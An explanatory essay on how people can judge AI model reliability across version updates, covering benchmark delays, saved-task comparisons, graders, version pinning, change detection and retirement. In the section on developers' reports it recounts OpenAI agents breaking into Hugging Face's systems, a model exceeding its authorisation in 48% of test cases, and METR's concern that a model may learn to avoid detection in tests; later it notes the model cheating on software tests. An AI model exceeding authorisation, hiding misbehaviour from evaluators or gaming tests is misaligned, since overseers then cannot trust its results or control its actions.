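That figure may be too pessimistic for users of today's frontier models. Fan and colleagues tested small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, and compared whole generations rather than minor updates. They modified four of the tests and limited answers to 64 tokens, even when a prompt asked the model to reason first. A model that reasons at length could run out of space before answering, so the limit may have caused some of the large changes. They also didn't keep the individual answers, so nobody can calculate from their data how many questions an old model got right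 but its successor got wrong.

### The delay before peer review

METR and ARC Prize publish quickly. Academic journals take longer because other experts review each study before publication. Zhou and colleagues first released their paper in March 2025, and it appeared in the journal *Nature* 13 months later, in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, one of the models in the study, from ChatGPT two months before the paper appeared in *Nature*.

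One paper can't show how long the delay usually is. Medical studies might take longer, because researchers may have to follow patients for months to learn whether a prediction was right. If a trial took six months and publication another 13, the results would appear about 19 months after it began. OpenAI will retire GPT-5.1 less than 17 months after adding it to its API, so a hospital that waited for the journal article would get results for a model it could no longer use.

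Researchers often release early versions of papers before peer review, which reduces this delay, but these versions haven't had the same scrutiny. The delay also matters less for a paper about a method. GPT-4o's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but anyone can test a newer model with the scales that Zhou and colleagues developed.

### Developers' reports and independent tests

Developers can test a model before anyone else, and they know which settings suit it. But they also choose which results to emphasise. In the opening of its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI cited the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness.

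Developers sometimes write the test as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

This is encouraging, but how much it proves depends partly on the number of cases. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 cases would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3%. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had also warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could be a bad sign, because a model might have learned to avoid detection. That model had shown considerable awareness of its situation and had reasoned about the test environment. METR thinks outsiders can't settle this question with ordinary pre-release tests, because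 they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Outside testers have less to gain from a good result, but they may depend on the developer for access. OpenAI let METR see GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and gave it a version without the usual restrictions. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. It advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

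METR also relied partly on OpenAI's own figures. METR's time horizons weren't robust, so it used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other models.

An independent test can also be a poor match for how a particular person uses a model. OpenAI correctly said that ARC Prize's standard harness worked differently from ChatGPT, though it had an interest in criticising the harness because its models had done poorly on it. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses, so readers can see how much a score depends on the set-up without relying on the developer's claims.

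### Do people use published scores well?

Even journalists who cover AI have misread published scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW. TNW admits that it made the same comparison. Astra's score came from an adapted harness and Sol's from the standard one. With the standard harness for both models, the improvement was 55 points instead of 92.

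This example doesn't show how often ordinary users make such mistakes or whether the mistakes affect their decisions. The experiments on trust offer some evidence about how people use accurate figures. With feedback, players in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game soon learned to use the confidence figure shown with each answer. However, their general impression of the assistant still swayed the doctors whom Srinivasan and Thomason studied.

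A published score is harder to use than these confidence figures because it doesn't apply to a particular answer and readers don't learn whether they have interpreted it correctly. The office worker who reads that a model scores 90.5% may assume it gets about nine in ten of her contracts right. If it gets only eight in ten right and she has stopped checking because of the score, she may not discover her mistake before the next version arrives.

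## Can users test each new version themselves?

Users can test a new version by giving it tasks whose right answers they already know. The office worker checks five answers a day, so if she saves them all, she has 200 tasks after 40 working days. She can reuse these tasks and their right answers when the provider replaces the old version, even though that version's record is then less useful. If comparing each new answer with the saved one takes two minutes, she can test the new version on all 200 tasks in under seven hours.

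### Building a set of saved tasks

For each task, she saves the request, any attached documents, the right answer and the old version's answer. The right answer can be a figure, such as an invoice total, or a list of points that a contract summary must include. She also notes the settings, because a different reasoning effort or tool could change the result.

The test set should include past failures, to show whether the new version has fixed known problems. The user should count these separately from her ordinary work, because some were bad luck and even the old version would probably do better on a second try. A set made up only of the old version's successes would instead favor the old version, since the new one could at best match its score.

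*Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) describes a method that requires less testing, for software that chooses between coding models. When a new version comes out, the software runs it only on problems that its predecessor failed. This left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it can't reveal whether the new version fails problems that its predecessor solved.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

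Suppose the old version gets 170 of her 200 tasks right and the new one gets 178.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 164 | 6 | 170 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

The new version fixes 14 cases and breaks six. Its compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right, is 164/170, or 96.5%. If she had rerun only the 30 old failures, she would have seen the 14 fixes but missed the six new errors, and would have put the new version's total at 184.

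To find out whether the gain could be luck, she needs only the 20 cases that changed. If neither version is better, each of these is equally likely to be a fix or a new error, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,6)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.12

Here C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 20. This is the exact McNemar test, and by convention statisticians treat a result below 0.05 as unlikely to be chance. A split of 15 to 5 would have given 0.04.

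The 95% interval for the gain runs from slightly below zero to about 8 percentage points, so a p of 0.12 doesn't show that the versions are equally good. Using the same tasks for both versions made this interval narrower. If she had given each version different tasks, she would have needed more than twice as many for the same precision.

The six new errors are worth reading one by one, because a saved answer may have been wrong or a request ambiguous. If the errors are real, she can look for a pattern. If the old version's right answers were spread evenly over her six kinds of task, four or more of the six errors would fall on the same kind by chance only about 5% of the time. Four errors on contracts would therefore be a good reason to start checking contract summaries again and to try the new version on more of them.

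She can also use a smaller set. Testing 36 tasks, six of each kind, takes just over an hour. If the new version fails on 20% of contracts, there is a 74% chance that it will fail on at least one of her six. If it fails on 5%, the chance is only 26%. To get a p-value below 0.05, she would need at least six changed cases, all in the same direction. A few dozen tasks can therefore reveal only large changes.

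### How organisations test

Tursio sells software that turns plain-English questions into database queries. It built the product on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k and refined its prompts, the written instructions to the model, until that model passed every test. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Tursio employees, reports that when the company ran the same tests on newer models, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. Both sometimes invented database columns or left out an instruction to sort the results.

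The old model had passed every test by design, so the newer ones could only match it or do worse. Much of the problem was the prompts. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than its predecessor and is less likely to guess what a prompt doesn't state. After Tursio rewrote the prompts to be more explicit, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Because Tursio keeps revising its prompts until the tests pass, this second perfect score is limited evidence of how well the new prompts work in general. To measure that, a company needs further tasks that it hasn't used to revise the prompts.

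Tursio also put together 110 questions based on customers' real workloads, including earlier failures and reworded versions of easy questions. Its first migration took a couple of months, but Tripathi and colleagues say a migration now takes a couple of weeks with these questions and a fixed procedure.

Individual users can have the same problem, because they get used to phrasing requests in ways that suit the old version. Before the office worker concludes that a new version is worse at a task, she should try asking more explicitly.

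Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that companies decide in advance what would make an update unacceptable. A company first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for the model's output. It then groups its tests by type of risk and sets a threshold for each group, so a higher average score can't offset a new security flaw. A "compatibility gate" holds back any update that misses a threshold until someone has reviewed it. In their example, the model must pass more than 95% of tests of database code, format all its structured data correctly and commit no security violations.

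A manual trial of this approach covered seven Claude models, using 25 programming prompts with three to five runs of each. Code for logging users in stayed reliable from one model to the next, but structured data did not. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra layers, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. The extra layers might not bother a person, but they could break a program that expects a particular format.

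Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent update, but with so few runs, the change could easily be ordinary variation. They report examples instead of failure rates and acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition. Their trial shows that this kind of testing can find problems, but it doesn't show how many problems the testing misses.

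Organisations can also automate the tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of core tasks and past failures whenever a company changes the model, its prompts or the documents it draws on. The tests check for specific faults, such as new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of private data, and don't require the new answers to match the old ones word for word. The company then accepts the update or returns to the old version.

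### Gradual rollout

Some failures are too rare to show up in saved tasks, so a company can also introduce a new version gradually. It might first run the version in the background without showing anyone its answers, then give it to 1% of customers, and then to more if nothing goes wrong.

Verint's question-answering product for customer service handles 5.3 million chats a month, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026). If 1% of those chats used a new version, a failure that affects one chat in 1,000 would occur about 53 times that month. A test of 200 saved tasks would have only an 18% chance of showing it. Somebody still has to notice the failures, which is hard if a wrong answer looks plausible.

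It makes sense to assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise the same person would switch between two versions with different errors and find it hard to learn either one's error boundary.

### What a first impression can show

Many people try out new models informally, a practice known as "vibe-testing". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical, and 82% said they had done this. They mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared models' answers side by side. The practice is also common among people who build AI products. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 19 of them, and 12 said they begin with informal checks. One, who was developing a writing assistant, scored different prompts out of ten in a large spreadsheet, but based the scores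 on whether the dialogue felt right.

Informal trials have the advantage of using the tester's own tasks and wording, which can affect which model seems better. Itzhak and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o on programming problems from the point of view of a beginner. GPT-5.1 won 9% of the comparisons with the original wording and 94% when they rewrote the problems as a beginner might ask them. However, AI models judged the style of the answers, and one of the three was GPT-5.1. A small check against human judges was inconclusive for the rewritten problems.

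A few prompts are enough to show that a version writes in an irritating style, refuses a routine request or can't read a certain type of file. They are much less useful for judging reliability. A model with a 5% error rate has a 60% chance of getting ten prompts in a row right.

First impressions also depend on what people have heard. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each use one of six GPT and Claude models for three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. Each person first read a description that either matched the model or made it sound better or worse than it was. People who had read the flattering description started with a higher opinion of the model. The gap narrowed as they used it but didn't close.

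People produced better work with better models, whatever they had read about them. Whether the model had met someone's expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work didn't. This finding may understate how much people notice quality, because GPT-5 scored the work and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who didn't agree with each other much better.

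A user who has just read a launch announcement can reduce this bias by hiding which version wrote which answer. A colleague could paste each pair of answers into a document in random order, and the user could choose the better one before learning which version wrote it.

### Tasks without a clear right answer

Blind comparison also works for letters, summaries and other tasks with many acceptable answers. If she compares 20 pairs of letters and prefers the new version's letter 14 times, the exact test again gives a p of about 0.12. Her preferences show only which letters she likes, so she also needs to check the letters for errors against a list of facts and requirements.

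Organisations with thousands of answers to grade often use another AI model to do it, but these graders make mistakes. When Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, Casey and colleagues compared several automatic graders with human judgement. On questions about customer-service documents, their best grader accepted about 90% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones. On a public set of questions, an off-the-shelf measure accepted 80% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, so a more accurate model would tend to score lower on it.

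Let t be the share of right answers that a grader accepts, f the share of wrong ones it accepts and a the model's true accuracy. The pass rate is then

t × a + f × (1 − a)

With t at 90% and f at 40%, true accuracies of 85% and 89% give pass rates of 82.5% and 84.5%, so a gain of 4 points looks like 2. A company that has measured t and f can estimate the true accuracy from the pass rate. Verint did this with a statistical method that also allows for uncertainty in t and f, which was large because the human assessors had seen few wrong answers. The best grader might have accepted anywhere from 19% to 58% of the wrong answers about customer service.

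Graders are AI models too, so their providers may replace them. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade how relevant a text was to a search query. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o mini was right and GPT-5 mini was wrong on 28% of all grades, which is nearly half of those GPT-4o mini had got right. The paper describes the 28% as a share of the old model's correct grades, but the share of correct grades fell from about 58% to 37%, a larger drop than that reading allows. The change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash was much smaller, at 2.3%.

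A company should therefore use the same grader for the old and new versions' answers, and check it against human judgement again whenever the model behind the grader changes.

### Variation between runs

A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose the old version always gets 150 of the 200 tasks right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 40 right half the time. It scores 170 on average. If the office worker runs this version twice, she will see about 10 apparent fixes and 10 apparent new errors in the second run.

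The six new errors in her comparison could therefore all be due to chance. To find out, she can run those six tasks five more times on each version. If the old version gets a task right every time and the new one gets it wrong every time, the new version is almost certainly worse at that task.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how misleading a single run can be. Two small Llama models, versions 3 and 3.1, each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. The ten runs indicated a real change on 425 questions. Comparing only one run of each version flagged changes on 329 questions, but 83 of those appeared to be noise, and the comparison missed 179 of the 425.

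These figures are uncertain because Cacioli counted any difference of more than about 17 percentage points as a real change. For a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of ten runs typically differ by about 22 points even if the model hasn't changed. So some of the 425 changes may also have been noise.

### What saved tasks leave out

A set of saved tasks can become too easy. If the old version gets 196 of 200 right, the new one can fix at most four. Even if it fixes all four and breaks nothing, the p-value is 0.125, which isn't convincing evidence that the new version is better. The easy tasks are still useful for finding new errors, but the user needs to add harder ones to measure improvement.

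If she posts her tasks online, or the provider trains on her conversations, a later version may also have learned the answers. It would then do better on her saved contracts than on new ones. She can test for this by changing the names and figures in some of the saved contracts and checking whether the score falls. Adding recent tasks also helps.

A user's saved tasks come from her work with the old version, so they don't test abilities that only the new one has. If the old version couldn't read handwriting, she probably stopped giving it handwritten notes and has none in her set. She could keep a list of requests she gave up on and try them on each new version.

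Saved tasks also don't identify which future requests will go wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs of new errors, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' probabilities. In one example of such an error, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 3 named the howler monkey. The best warning sign varied with the task and the pair of models, and combining several rarely helped. The method also needs access to a model's internal workings, which providers of closed models don't give.

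Long agent tasks take the most time to test. Running 200 of them three times on each of two versions produces 1,200 results. If each takes an hour to check, that is 30 weeks of full-time work, longer than GPT-5.6 Sol will have been in ChatGPT. Saving the old version's results halves the work for the next update, and software tests can check some results automatically, although METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on such tests. Checking one run of each of 20 tasks on the new version would take only 20 hours, but it would reveal only large changes. People who rely on agents for long tasks will therefore have to do much of their checking on real work after the update.

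## Does pinning a version keep experience valid?

Pinning keeps most of a user's experience with a version valid, because the same model still answers their requests. But other parts of the system can still change, and the provider eventually retires the version. People who use chat apps usually can't pin a version.

Suppose an accountant's office uses a pinned snapshot to read invoices, and has found errors in six of the 300 it checked. The office can expect the model to get about 2% of similar invoices wrong next month too. When a newer model comes out, the office can test it while the old one keeps reading invoices.

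Someone who picks GPT-5.6 Sol from the ChatGPT menu chooses only a product name. None of the chat apps that Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosed which snapshot such a name referred to, so she can't tell from the menu whether her experience still applies.

OpenAI said in 2023 that it lets API customers pin versions because a new model may do worse at some tasks, although most test results improve, according to a passage a developer quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

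### Snapshots and aliases at three providers

A customer who wants to pin a version has to know which identifiers are fixed, and the names themselves are a poor guide.

| Provider | Identifier | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | A dated snapshot |
| OpenAI | gpt-5.6-sol | A snapshot without a date |
| OpenAI | gpt-5.6 | An alias for gpt-5.6-sol |
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | A dated snapshot |
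| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-5 | An alias for the newest snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-6 | A fixed snapshot without a date |
| Google | gemini-3.5-flash | A stable model, which "usually" doesn't change |
| Google | gemini-flash-latest | An alias for the newest Flash release |

The identifiers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 look alike, but the first is an alias and the second is a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, identifiers since the Claude 4.6 generation have no date, and each refers to a single fixed model. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier and to release any update under a new one. It calls it a common misconception that dateless names always point to the latest version. Abraham and Bucknall describe the new rule correctly in one part of their paper but elsewhere give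 "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an example of an alias.

OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that its performance and behaviour stay consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists a dated snapshot, but its *GPT-5.6 Sol* and the equivalent page for GPT-6 Astra each list only an undated name. OpenAI calls these names "default snapshots", which suggests that they are fixed. However, it doesn't promise on those pages that they will always refer to the same model, and in 2023 its short name "gpt-4" was an alias.

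Google makes a weaker promise, that stable models "usually don't change", and recommends them for most software that customers depend on. It redirects a "latest" alias with every new release and emails customers two weeks beforehand. Two weeks is enough time to run a set of saved tasks, but not to gain much experience with the new model.

Some models have had no fixed identifier. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, researchers asked for a dated snapshot of the GPT-5 chat model, whose only name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", could refer to different versions over time. They wanted the model's behaviour to stay the same after they published their results, but didn't need to see OpenAI's hidden instructions to it. OpenAI removed the name from its API in July 2026.

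### What can change around a pinned model

Anthropic warns that the router, the safety filters and the method for choosing the next word can all change while the model's identifier stays the same. Anthropic considers such a change the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently. For example, pinning a version wouldn't have protected customers from the 2025 bug that sent some requests to the wrong servers.

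Instructions are easier for an API customer to control, because she writes most of them herself and can keep them fixed along with the model. In a chat app, the provider writes the system prompt and can change it at any time.

The company that hosts a model also matters, because hosts may round its numbers differently. For example, anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and both Together AI and Groq host it. Together AI's number format for the model is public, but Groq's isn't. A customer who switched from Together AI to Groq might get different answers from the same named model.

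A pinned model can still give different answers to the same prompt. Most services deliberately pick each word partly at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes two other causes. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group slightly affects the calculations. Successive requests may also go to different chips. So pinning can keep the model's error rate stable, but not every answer.

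The world can change too. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge ends on 16 February 2026. If the office worker uses it to look up regulations without a web search, it will make more errors as the rules change, even if nobody alters the model.

### How outsiders can test whether a model has changed

Customers can't inspect a model on a provider's servers, but they can compare its answers with earlier ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. They sent 25 prompts to two models and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions where both had the same token.

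Let s₁ be the average number of matches between two answers from the first model, s₂ the average for the second model, and s₁₂ the average when one answer comes from each. The test calculates

s₁ + s₂ − 2 × s₁₂

If the two models are the same, all three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same model match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different models match at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether this could be chance, a tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the result is at least as large.

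At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had stored the model's numbers less precisely or added a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-made. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In a harder version that compared characters, the test always detected when one model had replaced another, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected a switch between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B 76% of the time.

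Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper method. Some APIs report the model's probabilities for several possible next tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token and record these figures. They repeat this many times and test whether the averages have changed. To compare methods, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small models, for example by training a model on a few more conversations or deleting some of its weights.

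| Method | AUC for detecting changes | Cost of testing hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The cheap method could detect a single step of extra training, but it works only if the API returns the probabilities. On OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded also returned them. An endpoint is one model offered by one provider.

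*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this restriction. Its method looks for prompts whose answers change greatly with even a tiny change to the model, then sends those prompts again later. It needs only the text of the answers and costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

Someone with her own copy of an open-weight model can also compare a host's answers with the copy's. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer from the host and typically 100 from the copy, then ranks them all by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, the host's answer should be equally likely to land at any rank.

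### What the tests found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. With a false alarm rate of 1% per endpoint, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average.

Some of the differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as different from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

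Chauvin and colleagues tested 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The seven providers that served open-weight models had 34 of these, a rate of about one per endpoint per year. Azure, xAI and OpenAI together had the other three, a rate of about one per endpoint every four years.

None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year (3/6.9). To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported only large, sudden shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones.

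Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

A detected change may not affect how reliable the answers are. One of the 37 probably came from a superficial change in how the host converted tokens into text. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much two endpoints' answers differed and how much their accuracy differed on programming problems. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the saved tasks, not to discard everything learned about the model.

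The alarm also shows roughly when the system changed, which an accountant's office would take much longer to work out from errors alone. An hourly test that compares each day's results with the previous day's can date a large change to within about a day, so the office can tell which of its checked answers came from the old system.

Providers can make such monitoring harder. A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and keep its answers to them unchanged. Restrictions can also interfere unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token tests impossible there.

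### Content hashes and self-hosting

A content hash, a short code calculated from a file, gives better evidence that a model hasn't changed. Changing a single number in the file almost certainly produces a different code. Replicate labels its models with these codes and keeps older versions available, so an evaluator can request the same files months after she tested them. She still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the code.

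In principle, a provider could prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Producing such a proof is still too slow for everyday use. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a method called zkLLM takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Faster methods exist, but they also need the provider's cooperation.

A user who runs an open-weight model on her own computers doesn't need such a proof. She can calculate the hash herself, keep the same software and settings, and use the model for as long as she has suitable hardware. No provider can retire it or change its filters. In principle, she could keep adding to the same record of checked answers for years.

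However, the largest models need expensive chips and people who know how to run them. Gao and colleagues note that most users of Llama 3.1 405B have to rely on a hosting company because of its size. Open-weight models are also less capable than the best closed models, trailing them by about four months according to a May 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. Someone who downloads the best open model and keeps it for a year would then be about 16 months behind, if the frontier keeps moving at the same pace.

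Missing the improvements in newer models may matter little for routine work. If an office's invoices look much the same every year and the model already reads 98% of them correctly, a well-understood old model could be more useful than a better one with unfamiliar errors. A programmer who wants an agent to take on the longest tasks it can manage would lose much more by staying with an old version.

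### What happens at retirement

A pinned version on a provider's servers lasts only until the provider retires it. One of the longest-lived was the GPT-4 snapshot "gpt-4-0613", from June 2023. OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026, more than three years later. Most of the newer models lasted less than half as long in the API.

Another host may keep a model available after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it until the following August.

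A customer who moved to Bedrock could have kept the same model for almost five more months, but the system around it might have been different. Bedrock was one of the two services with the most failures in Gao and colleagues' tests of Llama models. Those results don't show how Bedrock ran Claude, but they are a good reason to rerun saved tasks after moving to a new host.

In some cases, OpenAI may let developers keep using a model after its shutdown date if they pay for reserved computing capacity through its sales team. By default, a version that a customer has trained further on their own data shuts down along with the original model.

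Whether a customer notices that a model has been retired depends on the host. According to Google, a request to a retired Gemini model on its cloud platform typically returns an error. The customer's software stops working, but she finds out that the model is gone. Groq's policy for Llama models was to redirect requests for old versions to newer ones automatically. This keeps the software running, but the customer may go on trusting a model that no longer answers her requests.

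### When does switching pay?

Staying on an old version means forgoing improvements. Suppose a new version is 3 percentage points more accurate at reading invoices and each error costs the office 10 minutes. Before relying on the new version, the office wants to check 139 answers, the number needed to measure an error rate of about 10% to within 5 points. Each check takes two minutes. Switching pays once the number of tasks exceeds

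(number of checks × time per check) / (gain in accuracy × cost of an error)

The checks take 139 × 2 = 278 minutes and the new version saves 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 minutes per invoice, so switching saves time overall after about 927 invoices. That takes 47 working days at 20 invoices a day, or 186 at five a day. The 186 days are longer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 119 working days in ChatGPT but about half of GPT-5.1's time in the API. If the gain were 1 point instead of 3, it would take 2,780 invoices, and if it were 10 points, 278.

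Switching may start to save time overall sooner than this, because the checks also catch errors. If the old version gets 13% of invoices wrong and the new one 10%, 139 checks will catch about 14 errors and save about 139 minutes. This halves the net time spent on checks, so switching saves time overall after about 463 tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the office knows how much better the new version is. A published gain of 3 points may not apply to its invoices, and checking 139 answers can't confirm it, because that measures the error rate only to within 5 points. Running both versions on the same saved invoices would give a more precise comparison. If the new version is no better at this work, the office has no reason to switch until the old one is retired.

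Waiting to upgrade also makes the eventual change larger. Suppose accuracy typically moves up or down by 5 points with each new version. Over four new versions, it typically moves by about 10 points rather than 20, because some of the changes cancel out. Under the weighting formula for old experience, 139 checked answers from the old version count as about 29 when judging the first new version, but only about eight when judging the fourth.

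But an office that moves with every version has to relearn four times. It needs about 110 new checks each time, or 440 in total, compared with 131 for a single large move. Skipping versions therefore saves checking, but the office uses a less accurate model in the meantime and may have to rewrite more of its instructions at once.

Old versions keep their weaknesses too. If the office knows its model misreads handwritten invoices, it can check those and lose little. A security weakness is more dangerous, because attackers have longer to find and share ways to exploit it. Providers sometimes modify a model to block such attacks. A customer on an older snapshot wouldn't get that fix, although she might benefit from better filters around the model.

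Staying on an older version can cost more or less than upgrading. In August 2026, OpenAI charged a promotional price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, while GPT-5.4, which was older still, cost $2.50 and $15.

OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. Pinning makes this possible by keeping the old version available. Many chat users can't make this comparison once the app moves them to a new model.

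### Long-term support

Some software makers offer long-term support versions, which they keep stable for several years, fixing security flaws but adding no features. *How can OpenAI balance rapid innovation with API stability guarantees?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, proposes the same for AI models. OpenAI would guarantee how long it supports each version, offer long-term versions to business customers and ensure that existing prompts keep working.

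The last of these would be hard to guarantee, because a language model can't be repaired one fault at a time, as ordinary software can. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on examples of computer code, their test detected a change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. Repairing a model's weights could therefore cause new errors in unrelated tasks. A provider might have to leave the weights alone and rely on filters, which can also change the answers.

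OpenAI's reasons for retiring models include freeing up computing capacity and simplifying developers' choice of model, which also count against long-term support. But keeping a single long-term version would barely complicate that choice, and customers who value stability could pay for the chips it occupies, as they may already be able to do by reserving capacity. Individual users probably couldn't afford this on their own, so they would need the provider to keep a shared version.

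If a version stayed available and unchanged for two years, the office worker could use it for about 520 working days. If she found no errors, it would take her 360 of those days to show that the error rate is below 1% for each of her six kinds of task. She would then have about 160 working days left to use what she had learned.
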